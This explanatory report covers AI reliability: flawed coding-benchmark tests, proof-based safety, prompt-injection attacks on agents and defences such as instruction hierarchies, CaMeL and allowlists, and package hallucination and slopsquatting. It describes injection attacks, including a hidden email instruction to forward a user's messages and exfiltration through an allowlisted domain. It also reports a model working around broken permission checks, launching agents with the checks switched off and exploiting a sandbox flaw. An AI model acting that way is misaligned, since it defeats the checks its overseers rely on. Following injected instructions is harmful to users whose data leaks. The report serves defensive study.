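Under the stronger tests in *SWE-ABS*, the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. If those tests are right, the agent failed 37.8% of the tasks, and the original tests missed about 44% of those failures (16.6% of all tasks). Earlier audits found fewer wrong patches. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study in which 7.8% of accepted patches from three systems were wrong, and another in which 12.75% of an older agent's 251 patches were wrong yet passed. The *SWE-ABS* tests may be more thorough, or they may reject some correct patches.

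Stronger tests can also reject correct patches. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that, before their main evaluation, Yu and colleagues found that 53 of the 500 tasks had new tests that depended on particular behaviour of the reference patch. They revised or removed these tests, but the final count still depends on the remaining tests being fair.

Tests written by people have this fault too. A test may call a function by a name that the task description never mentions, so a correct program that uses another name for it fails. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, checked a benchmark's 98 graded milestones for such tests and found that 25 involved names or file paths that a model couldn't have inferred. The affected parts of the code failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar unaffected parts. To confirm the cause, Ding removed a single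 hidden name from the reference solution, and the tests stopped compiling in 126 of 128 cases.

OpenAI found many faults of this type when it audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that a leading model had repeatedly failed. Whale Alert's *OpenAI audit says popular SWE-bench Verified benchmark is ‘contaminated’* (2026) reports that 59.4% of the audited tasks were flawed, including 35.5% that required unstated function names and 18.8% that tested for unrelated features. Flawed tasks are probably more common among those a model fails, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower. But the audit implies that at least 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, were flawed.

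OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. By July 2026, OpenAI had audited it too and judged about 30% of its tasks broken. The best models passed 80.3% of the public tasks. If 30% of those were broken, the models must have passed some of the broken ones, either because the tests were too lenient or because the models guessed or remembered details missing from the descriptions.

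A program can also pass fair tests and still be unacceptable to the people who asked for it, because the tests may cover only part of what they want. In *SWE-Gate*, Li (2026) took requirements from reviewers' comments on proposed changes to real projects and wrote separate tests for them. The models received these requirements along with each task. Of the 644 repairs that passed the functional tests, 221 (34%) broke at least one requirement.

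### Proving that a machine will act safely

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose using proof to make AI systems safe in the physical world. A developer would write a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier would then produce an auditable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. In an uncertain environment, the proof might establish only that the probability of a violation stays below some limit.

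Suppose a warehouse robot must never hit a stationary obstacle. The world model could give its stopping distance as

vt + v²/(2d)

where v is the robot's speed, t is the delay before the brakes act, and d is the deceleration. At 2 metres per second, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the robot needs 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4 metres. A verifier can therefore prove that it will always stop in time if it brakes 1.5 metres away. But on a wet floor that halves the deceleration, the robot needs 2.4 metres. It hits the obstacle, although the proof contains no mistake.

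The main objection to the proposal is that nobody can prove a world model or a specification correct. A proof relates one formal description to another, and only observation can show that the real world behaves as the model assumes. The specification is often even harder to get right. "Never hit an obstacle" is easy to write as a formula, but "never harm anyone" isn't, and a developer who leaves out one kind of harm gets a valid proof that doesn't cover it.

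Dalrymple and colleagues state that the guarantee is relative to the world model, so their proposal doesn't depend on proving that model correct. Engineers can inspect and test written assumptions more easily than assumptions encoded in a neural network's weights. The model also doesn't have to be exact if it is pessimistic enough. If the developer allows for any deceleration down to 0.8, the stopping distance rises to 2.9 metres, and a robot that brakes 3 metres away is safe on the wet floor too, although it often stops sooner than it needs to. The developer can add a monitor that measures the actual braking and slows the robot down when the floor is worse than the model allows.

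This is a good reply for braking, where engineers know the physics and can measure the model's error. It is much less convincing for an AI that gives medical advice or negotiates contracts. People's reactions vary so much that a model pessimistic enough to cover them all would probably forbid nearly everything useful. The proposal therefore seems most promising for machines with a narrow job in a well-understood setting.

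### What an adversary would target

A valid proof covers every input that meets the theorem's conditions, so distribution shift within those conditions can't undermine it. The zlib theorem, for example, holds for unusual files as well as ordinary ones. An adversary gains almost nothing by supplying the proof, because the kernel applies the same rules whoever wrote it. To get a false theorem accepted, they would need a bug in every kernel the user runs.

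The statement is an easier target. Someone who supplies both the statement and the proof can hide a weakened definition in thousands of lines of code that still compile. Users can prevent this by writing the statement themselves, using definitions that people have already reviewed.

An adversary can also choose inputs that the statement doesn't cover. The zlib theorem applies only to files that the library's own compressor produced. People also decompress files from strangers, and the theorem doesn't establish what happens when one of those is malicious.

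Anyone who can read a finite test suite can write a program that passes every test and misbehaves on some other input. A model can learn to do much the same if its training rewards passing the tests. Hidden tests make this harder, but they have to be kept from the model as well as from people.

Checking a program or a proof can also mean running someone else's code. Code with access to the machine could alter the tests or the reported result, so the check needs protection. The Xena post describes putting Anthropic's proof in a sandbox, an isolated environment, before first trying to compile it, because AI-generated code could in theory delete files. Lean's new rechecking command uses a sandbox by default. But isolation doesn't protect a check that depends on outside data. For example, if an adversary can change the tax rate in a database, a calculator that uses that rate will confirm the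 wrong total.

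## Allowlists and trained resistance in agents that act

An agent is a system in which a language model can use tools, such as an email account, a browser or a payment service. The model's output takes effect as soon as a tool runs, so a wrong output can send a message, make a purchase, delete a file or install a program before anyone has read it.

Prompt injection is much more dangerous when a model can act. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email with a hidden instruction to forward the last month of internal messages to an outside address. The user asks only for a summary of the inbox, but if the attack succeeds, the agent follows the instruction as though it came from the user. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without knowing who will open it. Users can still doubt a wrong answer that a RAG system takes from a false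 document, but they may never notice that an agent has forwarded the messages.

A developer can train the model to ignore such instructions, or limit what the agent can do if the model follows one.

### Teaching a model whose instructions count

A model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of an email as one sequence of tokens. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compares this to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges, including programs from strangers. Real operating systems give programs different levels of access, so the paper proposes training models to defer to the more privileged source when instructions conflict. Usually the developer ranks above the user, and the user ranks above text from web pages, files and other tool outputs.

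According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the 2024 version of the instruction hierarchy had three levels. Its researchers trained GPT-3.5 on synthetic examples of conflicting instructions, using supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. The 2026 method has five levels and makes the training loss depend on how serious a violation is. Going from three levels to five raises the number of pairs that can conflict from three to ten, so each added level needs more training examples and tests.

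*SecAlign* (2024) treats resistance to injection as a preference between two answers. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) refines the method, and its recipe runs as follows:

1. Take an instruction and the text it applies to, such as "Summarise this review" and a hotel review.
2. Take a second instruction from the same dataset, such as "Name three French rivers", and insert it at a random place in the review.
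3. Have the original model do each task separately. The summary becomes the preferred answer and the list of rivers becomes the rejected one.
4. Train the model with DPO to prefer the summary when it sees the review with the inserted instruction.

The rule determines which answer is preferred, so nobody has to judge them. Both answers come from the model itself, so training changes little apart from which instruction the model follows. The inserted instruction is placed at a random position because, if it always came last, the model could learn to ignore the last lines of a document. After training, the model runs as fast as before.

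Users sometimes want an agent to follow instructions in a document, for example when they ask it to work through a colleague's to-do list. A model that ignored every instruction in its data would refuse. The hierarchy handles this case better because the to-do list doesn't conflict with the user's request. But an attacker's instruction doesn't have to openly conflict with the request either. If a user asks an agent to reply to an email, and the email includes an instruction to send a copy to a second address, the model has to guess whether the user would object.

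### Trying more than once

A defence that fails on 1% of attempts has about a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 independent attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). To keep that chance below 1%, it could fail only about once in 10,000 attempts.

Some targets are easier than others, so real attempts aren't independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for 1, 10 and 100 attempts on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. The table compares these results with two calculations. One assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed on every target. The other assumes that attacks never work on 40% of targets and have a 7.8% chance per attempt on the rest.

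| Attempts | Measured success | Equal targets | Unequal targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 33.4% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% | 60.0% |

The 40% and 7.8% are values chosen to fit the data, and real targets probably vary more gradually. Still, the comparison illustrates that the measured rate rises more slowly than it would if all targets were equally hard, because the targets that survive ten attempts are mostly the hard ones. The slower rise doesn't protect the owner of an easy target, where at least one of 100 attempts would almost always succeed.

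### How often attacks succeed in 2026

Gray Swan's benchmark for the first half of 2026 has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which it selected from public competitions. The attacks try to make agents leak private data, destroy files, compromise systems or move money. Anthropic reports these results for its own models:

| | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
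| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most others had rates between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan ran the Claude models without their special protections against injection, so the comparison doesn't seem to favour Anthropic in that respect.

These rates depend on which attacks are in the benchmark. The Decoder earlier reported a 15-attempt rate of 2.0% for Opus 5. Anthropic's September figure of 4.8% includes nine new scenarios and 670 new attacks. The test conditions also changed, but the new attacks probably explain much of the increase.

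Attackers who adapt to a defence succeed far more often than tests with a fixed set of old attacks suggest. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. The last two columns show results with added probes, which inspect what a tool returns and flag likely injections before the model acts.

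| | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes | Scenarios broken with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% | 12.8% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% | 18.2% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% | 15.8% | 35 of 40 |

The percentages are shares of all attempts, with the models' extended reasoning switched on. Opus 5 resisted the earlier attacker better than Fable 5.1 did, but did much worse against the stronger one. The probes cut the attacker's success rate against Fable 5.1 by more than three-quarters. But with 200 attempts the attacker still broke 36 of the 40 scenarios, compared with 38 without the probes.

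Every successful attack on Fable 5.1 in this test went through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A separate classifier flags requests that may involve cybersecurity misuse and sends them to Opus 4.8, which received about 64% of the requests in this test. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. This is encouraging evidence for training, but the classifier may have removed the most attack-like requests and left Fable 5.1 with easier ones. Users of the product also face the risk from Opus 4.8, even if they think they are using Fable 5.1.

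Anthropic describes these conditions as highly permissive because the attacker practised on the same scenarios used in the test. Real attackers usually can't do that, and repeated attempts make them more likely to be noticed. The 56.9% is therefore a stress-test result rather than an estimate of everyday risk.

Resistance also varies with how an agent works. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 all failed in a constrained coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was still 57.1%. Newer models are much more resistant when they work through a screen. In Anthropic's September test of 14 such cases, only 2 of 2,800 attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded.

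For agents that use a web browser, Anthropic combines the probes with a second classifier that blocks potentially dangerous actions. With both in place, no attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 110 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. Without them, 29 attempts succeeded across ten scenarios. One layer inspects incoming text and the other inspects outgoing actions, so they are less likely to fail together than two copies of one detector. Zero successes in 110 scenarios is still statistically compatible with attacks working in up to 2.7% of scenarios. Anthropic's researchers also developed the attacks against an older model, not against the two layers.

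### Whether training can ever be enough

According to the blog SuperAlign, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre thinks developers may never get rid of prompt injection by improving the model alone, since today's models have no reliable way to tell instructions from data. The Decoder reports that OpenAI made a similar admission in December 2025.

Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan explain, in an essay quoted by Willison (2025), that models have no mechanism for marking some tokens as more privileged than others. A developer can put markers around untrusted text, but an attacker can write the same markers. If the model has learned a hierarchy, an attacker can claim a higher rank in it. An operating system avoids this problem because a program can't gain access by describing itself as important.

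*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) argues more generally that building a model that is always helpful and harmless is like building software that always is. Decades of work on computer security have taught engineers not to rely on that, so they first decide what an attacker could control, then design the system to withstand it.

These arguments are good reasons not to expect a guarantee from training. Wolf and colleagues' theorem is another, since it shows that, under its assumptions, some prompt can bring out any behaviour that training has made rare but not eliminated. But these reasons don't imply that the failure rate must stay high. Fable 5.1's results on the fixed benchmark are far better than those of most competitors, and Anthropic has described Opus 5 as nearly immune to injection in the company's own software.

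The acceptable rate of successful attacks depends on what the agent can do. On the fixed benchmark, attacks succeeded in 5 of 7,124 runs (0.07%) with Fable 5.1. If attempts were independent, 1,000 of them would have about a 50% chance of at least one success. That risk might be acceptable for an agent that sorts photographs, since the user can sort them again, but it would be reckless for one that can empty a bank account.

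### Limiting what the agent can do

An external limit checks the model's chosen action before the tool runs. The ground truth is a list of permitted actions or a person's decision. Amer and colleagues proved that enforcing a list at this point can be exact, and it doesn't require detecting the injection.

Anthropic notes that any agent is exposed if it can both read private data and act on the user's behalf. Removing one of those abilities is often the simplest remedy. An agent that only summarises an inbox doesn't need a tool for sending mail, and without one it can't forward anything, even if an email contains hidden instructions to do so. Tasks that need both abilities require narrower limits.

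| Limit | What it stops | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No tool for sending mail | Forwarding messages to anyone | A misleading summary |
| Mail only to colleagues | Forwarding messages to a stranger | The wrong file goes to a colleague |
| Only named websites | Sending data to an unknown site | Misuse of a named site |
| A person approves each payment | Payments that look wrong | Payments that look right |

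These limits don't weaken when the agent reads unfamiliar text, because they don't depend on the text. Unfamiliar inputs do, however, cause more false rejections. For example, an agent restricted to a list of ten airlines can't book the cheapest flight if an eleventh airline sells it.

The agent must also be unable to change the limit. While monitoring its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases where the model worked around broken permission checks and very rare cases where it launched further agents with the checks switched off. These incidents made up less than 0.01% of monitored outputs. No attacker was involved, and the model was trying to finish the user's task. An outside tester saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside it. A permission check that runs inside the agent's own workspace is therefore weaker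 than one on a separate system.

### Keeping the plan away from the data

Allowlists of tools and sites don't help much when a task needs both private data and a way to send it, as when a user writes, "Send the price in the builder's latest email to my accountant." Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) designed CaMeL to deal with this by separating the model that plans from the model that reads untrusted text. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's parts.

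1. A privileged model reads this request and nothing else. It writes a plan: find the builder's latest email, extract the price, look up the accountant in the user's contacts, and send the price there.
2. An interpreter, which is an ordinary program, carries out the plan and fetches the email.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the price.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from. The price came from the builder's email, and the address came from the user's contacts.
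5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a security policy, such as a rule that recipients must come from the user or the user's contacts.

If the email contains a hidden instruction to send the user's files elsewhere, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model can't send anything. If the user had asked the agent to use an address given in the email, an attacker could change that address, but the interpreter would have a record that it came from the email and would block the message under the policy.

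*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with injected instructions, while completing a comparable share of tasks. It contrasts CaMeL with fine-tuning and prompt warnings, which offer no formal guarantee and remain vulnerable to attackers who adapt.

The separation makes some requests difficult. If the user asks the agent to do whatever the builder's email requests, the privileged model can't write a useful plan, because it isn't allowed to read the email. The same applies to any task where each step depends on what the previous page contained. A strict policy can also block legitimate work, for example when the accountant has a new address that appears only in an email. Someone then has to approve an exception.

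CaMeL also leaves a specification gap, because its policy limits where data goes but doesn't establish that the data is true. Hidden text could cause the quarantined model to report a price of £9,000 instead of £6,000, and the plan would send the wrong figure to the intended recipient.

### How allowlists fail

An attacker can misuse an item on an allowlist. VentureBeat describes how researchers got data out of an agent through a domain on its allowlist. An allowlist of sites limits where an agent can send data, but not what it sends or, on a site with many users, whose account receives it. A narrower rule could let the agent read from a site but not upload to it, or could restrict the agent to the customer's own account.

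Allowlists also tend to grow, since each refusal gives someone a reason to add an entry. The risk can grow faster than the list. An agent that can read from 5 sources and send to 5 destinations has 25 possible routes for a leak, and one with 20 of each has 400. Someone may have reviewed all 40 entries carefully without considering most of those 400 routes.

Allowlist entries can become unsafe after somebody approves them. If a company lets its domain name lapse, a stranger can register it and inherit its place on the list. A former supplier can stay on a payments list for years. Giving every entry an expiry date would require someone to renew or remove it, although a busy administrator might renew them all without checking.

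Human approval can fail in the same way. Suppose an agent asks its user to approve 50 actions a day, and one request in 5,000 is harmful. The user will see a harmful request about once every 100 days, after approving nearly 5,000 harmless ones. A user who has stopped reading the requests will approve that one too, so the check misses every harmful request and only slows the agent down.

An agent may be safer if it asks for approval less often. If it needs approval only for payments to new recipients and for permanent deletions, the user might see two requests a week and read both. Each request also has to contain enough information for the user to decide. A request that shows the recipient's full address and the name of the attached file is much more useful than "Send email?"

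### A short list of acne treatments

Allowlists can also limit an AI that acts outside software. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI prescribes acne treatment to adults without an office visit. The AI bases its choice on photographs of the face and structured clinical data, and it can prescribe only preapproved treatments (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). The pilot covers only treatments applied to the skin and excludes severe acne.

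The list limits the harm from both mistakes and deception. Someone who submitted false photographs might get an unsuitable cream but couldn't get an opioid. False rejections do little damage, because a patient the system can't treat can still see a doctor. The pilot also needs physicians, because the list doesn't ensure that the patient has acne or that the cream is right for them.

Physician review loosens in three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it. For the next 500, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, physicians review a sample each week. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. If physicians disagreed with 4% and each patient had one prescription, they would correct about 4 prescriptions in the first stage before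 patients received them. In the second stage, about 20 patients would receive a prescription that a physician later disagreed with.

Cost is one likely reason to loosen the review. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) gives a starting price of $4.99 a month, which would leave little money for a physician's time.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) restricts Nolla to the services in its filed proposal and requires signed, written approval from all parties for any change, which makes it hard for the service to grow unnoticed. Nolla's terms of service can't exclude its liability for physical harm caused by the AI's output, so the company has a financial reason to keep checking that output even when the physicians see only a sample.

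In the final stage, repeated sampling improves the reviewers' chances of finding a fault. If 1% of prescriptions are unsuitable, a random sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one. Weekly samples would probably expose a recurring fault within a few weeks, but most of the patients it affected would already have their prescriptions.

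## Invented software packages, where all the remedies have been compared

Nolla's AI chooses from a short list of skin treatments, but a coding model that recommends software has hundreds of thousands of options, and it sometimes recommends a package that doesn't exist. Researchers have tried nearly every remedy described so far on this error, partly because it is easy to detect by looking up the package's name.

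Python programmers download packages, which are bundles of reusable code, from a public registry called PyPI, and JavaScript programmers use one called npm. The command `pip install` followed by a name fetches a package from PyPI. If the name doesn't exist, the command fails and the programmer loses a few minutes. But anyone with an email address can register an unused name, and neither registry reviews first uploads. An attacker can therefore upload malicious code under a name that models tend to invent, and wait for someone to follow a model's advice. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation with coining the term "slopsquatting" for this attack.

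### How often models invent packages

*Package Hallucinations* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2025) summarises the first large study of the problem, which covered 16 models from 2023 and 2024. About 19.6% of the packages the models recommended didn't exist (papers that cite the study give 19.7%). The rate averaged about 5% for commercial models and 21% for open ones, and the models invented 205,474 different names. When the researchers repeated a prompt, about 45% of the invented names came back every time. This repetition makes the errors useful to an attacker, who can predict which names will come up again.

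In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026.

| Model | Invented share of packages mentioned |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% |

DeepSeek's model, the only one of the five with downloadable weights, now invents packages about as often as the others. But the lowest rate among the five is no lower than GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59% in the original study. These rates may be too high for a current coding agent, because the five models had no tools for looking packages up and stronger models have come out since. The prompts have also been public since January 2025, so if the models saw them in training, the rates could be too low for new questions.

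The errors are also concentrated in a small set of names. The five models invented 2,282 different names between them, including 104 that all five invented. Those 104 names account for 42% of the invented mentions (2,699 of 6,363). An attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' models at once.

Attackers don't yet seem to be doing this on a large scale. About six months after the test, 25 of the 2,282 names had owners, and at least one of those packages had contained malware. Some of the other owners may be researchers or people protecting the names. Churilov also found that the models still suggest at least 23 names that once hosted malware, which the registries have since removed.

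### Mistakes in the ground truth

These rates depend on the list of real packages being right. Churilov originally reported rates of 4.6% to 6.1%, and a later correction lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the correction removed 296 of 1,394 supposed inventions. In 189 of those, the model had correctly used the name Python code uses to import a real package, which can differ from its name in the registry, as when PyYAML is imported with `import yaml`. Another 51 were real packages missing from Churilov's list, which dated from 2025.

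Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, found a different mistake. A checker that relies on PyPI alone counts modules such as `math` as invented, because they come with Python and PyPI doesn't list them. In their tests of small models, this mistake raised the apparent rate of invented packages for Python from 24.7% to 32.3%. It added 9.4 points to the rate with self-critique, which made self-critique look slightly worse than a method it had narrowly outperformed. Churilov looked for the same mistake and found none, so it doesn't affect every earlier study.

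High rates for the Rust language also need careful interpretation. Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026) report in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* that 22% of the packages in code from six models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Opus, were hallucinations. But 45% of these were real modules that the model had referred to incorrectly. Five of the ten most common "invented" names are standard Rust types, such as `HashSet`, with a stray "t" in front. We suspect the software that extracted the names misread tab characters. Many of these errors would stop a program from compiling, but they give an attacker little to exploit, because Rust downloads a package only if the programmer also lists it in a separate file.

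### Fine-tuning compared with a list

In *PackMonitor*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compare an internal fix with an external one on the same two models. For the internal fix, they use versions that Spracklen and colleagues had already fine-tuned on answers without invented packages. The external fix, PackMonitor, uses constrained decoding so that the model can only name packages listed on PyPI. The table also gives scores on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems marked automatically by running tests.

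| | DeepSeek-Coder: invented | DeepSeek-Coder: HumanEval | CodeLlama: invented | CodeLlama: HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 16.14% | 72.6% | 26.28% | 18.3% |
| Fine-tuning | 2.66% | 45.7% | 10.27% | 4.3% |
| PackMonitor | 0% | 72.6% | 0% | 18.3% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the invented packages, but DeepSeek-Coder lost more than a third of its HumanEval score and CodeLlama lost about three-quarters. Retrieval and self-critique, which need no retraining, did less harm but removed fewer invented packages. Retrieval lowered DeepSeek-Coder's rate of invented packages only to 12.24%. Self-critique lowered CodeLlama's only to 25.51%, as we would expect if the model is as confident in its invented names as in real ones.

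PackMonitor has to restrict package names without restricting the rest of the answer. A parser follows the text as the model writes it and distinguishes prose, ordinary code and install commands. PackMonitor doesn't intervene until `pip install` appears in a code block. From then until the end of the line, it masks every token that can't lead to one of 706,618 names from PyPI.

PackMonitor finds the permitted tokens with a finite automaton built from the list. If the list contained only `numpy`, `numba` and `nltk`, the automaton would permit "py" and "ba" after "num" but block "eric". It would also block a space or line break, because "num" isn't a complete name. After `numpy`, the model could end the line or start another name from the list. Building the automaton for about 700,000 names takes 4.4 seconds, so PackMonitor builds it once and then loads a saved copy in less than a tenth of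 a second. In tests on five models, answers took 7% to 28% longer to generate.

PackMonitor's two main results are unsurprising. Its 0% rate of invented packages follows from the design, as does OpenAI's 100% for valid layouts. Its HumanEval scores stayed the same because those problems ask for code rather than install commands, so the mask didn't affect the answers.

The guarantee is also limited to names after `pip install` in a chat answer. It doesn't cover names in import statements or in the files where many projects list the packages they need. Coding agents often write these lists, and another program later installs every package on them.

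Even where the mask works, the model may recommend a real package that doesn't suit the task. In a separate test, CodeLlama recommended 1,514 packages with the mask and 1,004 without it. All 1,514 existed, but the test didn't measure how many were useful. The rate of invention can't be the only measure, because in the same test, combining retrieval with self-critique cut CodeLlama's rate from 6.3% to 1.3%, but the model then recommended only 231 packages.

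Customers can't add a mask like this to a commercial service that keeps its token probabilities private, but they can check the finished answer. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) describes a coding agent that extracts package names from an answer, tests them, and asks the model to try again if any look invented. If the model keeps failing, the agent gives the task to another model.

### How far an edit to the weights carries

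Full fine-tuning changes all of a model's weights to fix one kind of error. BOUND, a method from Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing*, changes far fewer. It starts with 50 prompts on which the model often invents packages and works as follows:

1. It measures how strongly each of the model's weight matrices affects the preference for invented names over real ones, and selects the top five.
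2. It attaches a small set of trainable numbers to each of the five, about 731 kilobytes in total, and leaves the original weights alone.
3. It trains these numbers to make real packages more probable and invented ones less probable, with a penalty for changing the model's other predictions.

Without the training on real packages, the share of answers with at least one real package fell from 82% to 15%, because the models mostly stopped naming packages.

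The researchers then tested the edited models on tasks less and less like the ones used for the edit, which makes BOUND a useful measurement of distribution shift. The table gives averages for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

| Test | Invented before | Invented after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompts used for the edit | 44.6% | 9.0% | 79.9% |
| New prompts of the same kind | 44.2% | 15.3% | 65.4% |
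| Writing install commands | 33.4% | 22.0% | 34.0% |
| Writing code | 26.2% | 22.8% | 12.8% |

All the rates are high because the researchers chose prompts that often led models to invent packages. The edit helped less as the task changed, whereas a lookup would give the same answer for a given name in all four tests. The edit seems to have taught the models partly about packages and partly about one way of asking for them.

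Full fine-tuning on the same 50 prompts generalised less well to new prompts. It cut DeepSeek-Coder's rate of invented packages from 41% to 2% on the training prompts, but the rate was still 21% on new ones. When a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 was asked for install commands, its rate fell to zero because it no longer named any packages.

*LLM Ghostbusters* (Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues, 2026) describes Adaptive Unlearning, a method that uses more varied training. The model answers a prompt, a program looks up each package named in the answer, and training makes the real names more probable and the invented ones less probable. When a prompt stops producing invented names, the model rewords it and the process repeats. This cut a 7-billion-parameter model's rate of invented packages from 21.2% to 2.6%, while its average coding score rose slightly, from 67.0% to 68.6%. A 16-billion-parameter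 model's rate fell from 27.8% to 6.1%, but its coding score also fell, from 77.4% to 73.2%.

These results are much better than the earlier fine-tuning results, so an internal fix needn't ruin a model's coding. However, the 40 test prompts were rewordings of the 20 training prompts. The 88% reduction on the smaller model is therefore most comparable to the second row of the BOUND table and may not hold for a different kind of task.

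### Retrieval across four languages

Djire and colleagues compared retrieval, which here adds the names of relevant packages to the prompt, with six other methods that need no retraining. They tested eight small models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Retrieval did best overall, cutting the average rate of invention from 29.7% to 18.1%. The effect varied by programming language, as these averages of the published results show.

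| Language | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 22.2% | 11.5% |
| JavaScript | 23.4% | 36.1% |
| Ruby | 35.1% | 11.7% |
| Rust | 38.2% | 13.3% |

Retrieval made seven of the eight models worse at JavaScript, which a developer who tested only Python would not have discovered. Djire and colleagues don't establish the cause, but they recommend checking the index of npm packages or the search settings before using retrieval.

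According to the abstract, retrieval lowered the rate in 18 of 32 cases, each a pairing of one model with one language. But in the detailed results, retrieval lowered the rate in 24 cases and had the lowest rate of any method in 19.

The large improvement for Rust may not extend to whole programs. It comes from requests for lists of packages, and Djire and colleagues did not test retrieval on whole programs. When Zheng and colleagues asked for code and supplied names from the 10,000 most downloaded Rust packages, the rates of three models changed by between −1.9 and +0.3 points. Nearly half the errors in their study were misused modules, which a list of packages does little to correct.

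Djire and colleagues also tested prompts that name a fake package and tell the model to install and use it. A user might write such a prompt in good faith after reading a misleading web page. For Gemma 3 4B, the share of invented JavaScript packages rose from 14.6% to 88.6%. The largest rise reported in the abstract is 45 points, but the detailed results show average rises of 20.6 to 58.1 points, depending on the model.

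Retrieval or self-critique gave the lowest rate in 29 of the 32 cases, but the lowest rates across all 32 still ranged from 11.4% to 87.2%. The models tended to follow the prompt, often even when they were shown real names. A registry lookup would have rejected all the fake Python and JavaScript names, because the researchers had confirmed that neither registry contained them. The wording of a prompt can't change what a registry contains, but an attacker can add a fake name by registering it.

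### When the attacker registers the name

An invented package name does little harm until someone registers it, but after that the package passes an existence check. Checking names against the live registry therefore prevents failed installations but doesn't block packages that an attacker has registered under invented names. Spracklen and colleagues, in their 2025 summary, call confidence in such checks an illusion.

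The average miss rate understates what an attacker could get past a live check. Only about 1% of the invented names in Churilov's study gained an owner within six months, so the check would still have rejected nearly all of them. But an attacker would register the names that models repeat most. If all 104 shared names had malicious owners, the check would miss 42% of the mentions of invented names. The real maximum is lower, because the registries block some of these names and reserve others for particular organisations, though the rest cost nothing to register.

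Training against a registry has the same weakness. *LLM Ghostbusters* warns that if an attacker registers an invented name before training, the lookup labels it as real, and training makes the model more likely to recommend it. Nothing in the process reveals the mistake, so the researchers advise developers to train with a saved copy of the registry that someone has checked for such names.

A saved copy also helps a check that runs after training, because it can't contain names that attackers register later. But the check will then reject legitimate packages that are newer than the copy. PackMonitor's list had 706,618 names, while Churilov counted about 857,000 on PyPI in July 2026. A system still using the older list would reject roughly 150,000 packages, most of which are probably harmless.

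The BOUND researchers counted a package as real only if it had a release before the model's training data ended, which could reduce this problem. An attacker who studies a new model to find the names it invents can register them only after that date, so the rule would reject those packages. It would still accept a package whose name earlier models had also invented, if someone registered it before the cut-off. The rule should cause few false rejections when a model works from memory, since the model knows little about later packages. It would be much more restrictive for an agent that reads current documentation and finds a useful package first released last month.

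A vetted list contains only packages that a person or a security company has reviewed. Checking a package against this list tests whether the package is acceptable, not just whether it exists.

| List | Invented name, registered by an attacker | Honest new package |
|---|---|---|
| Live registry | Accepted | Accepted |
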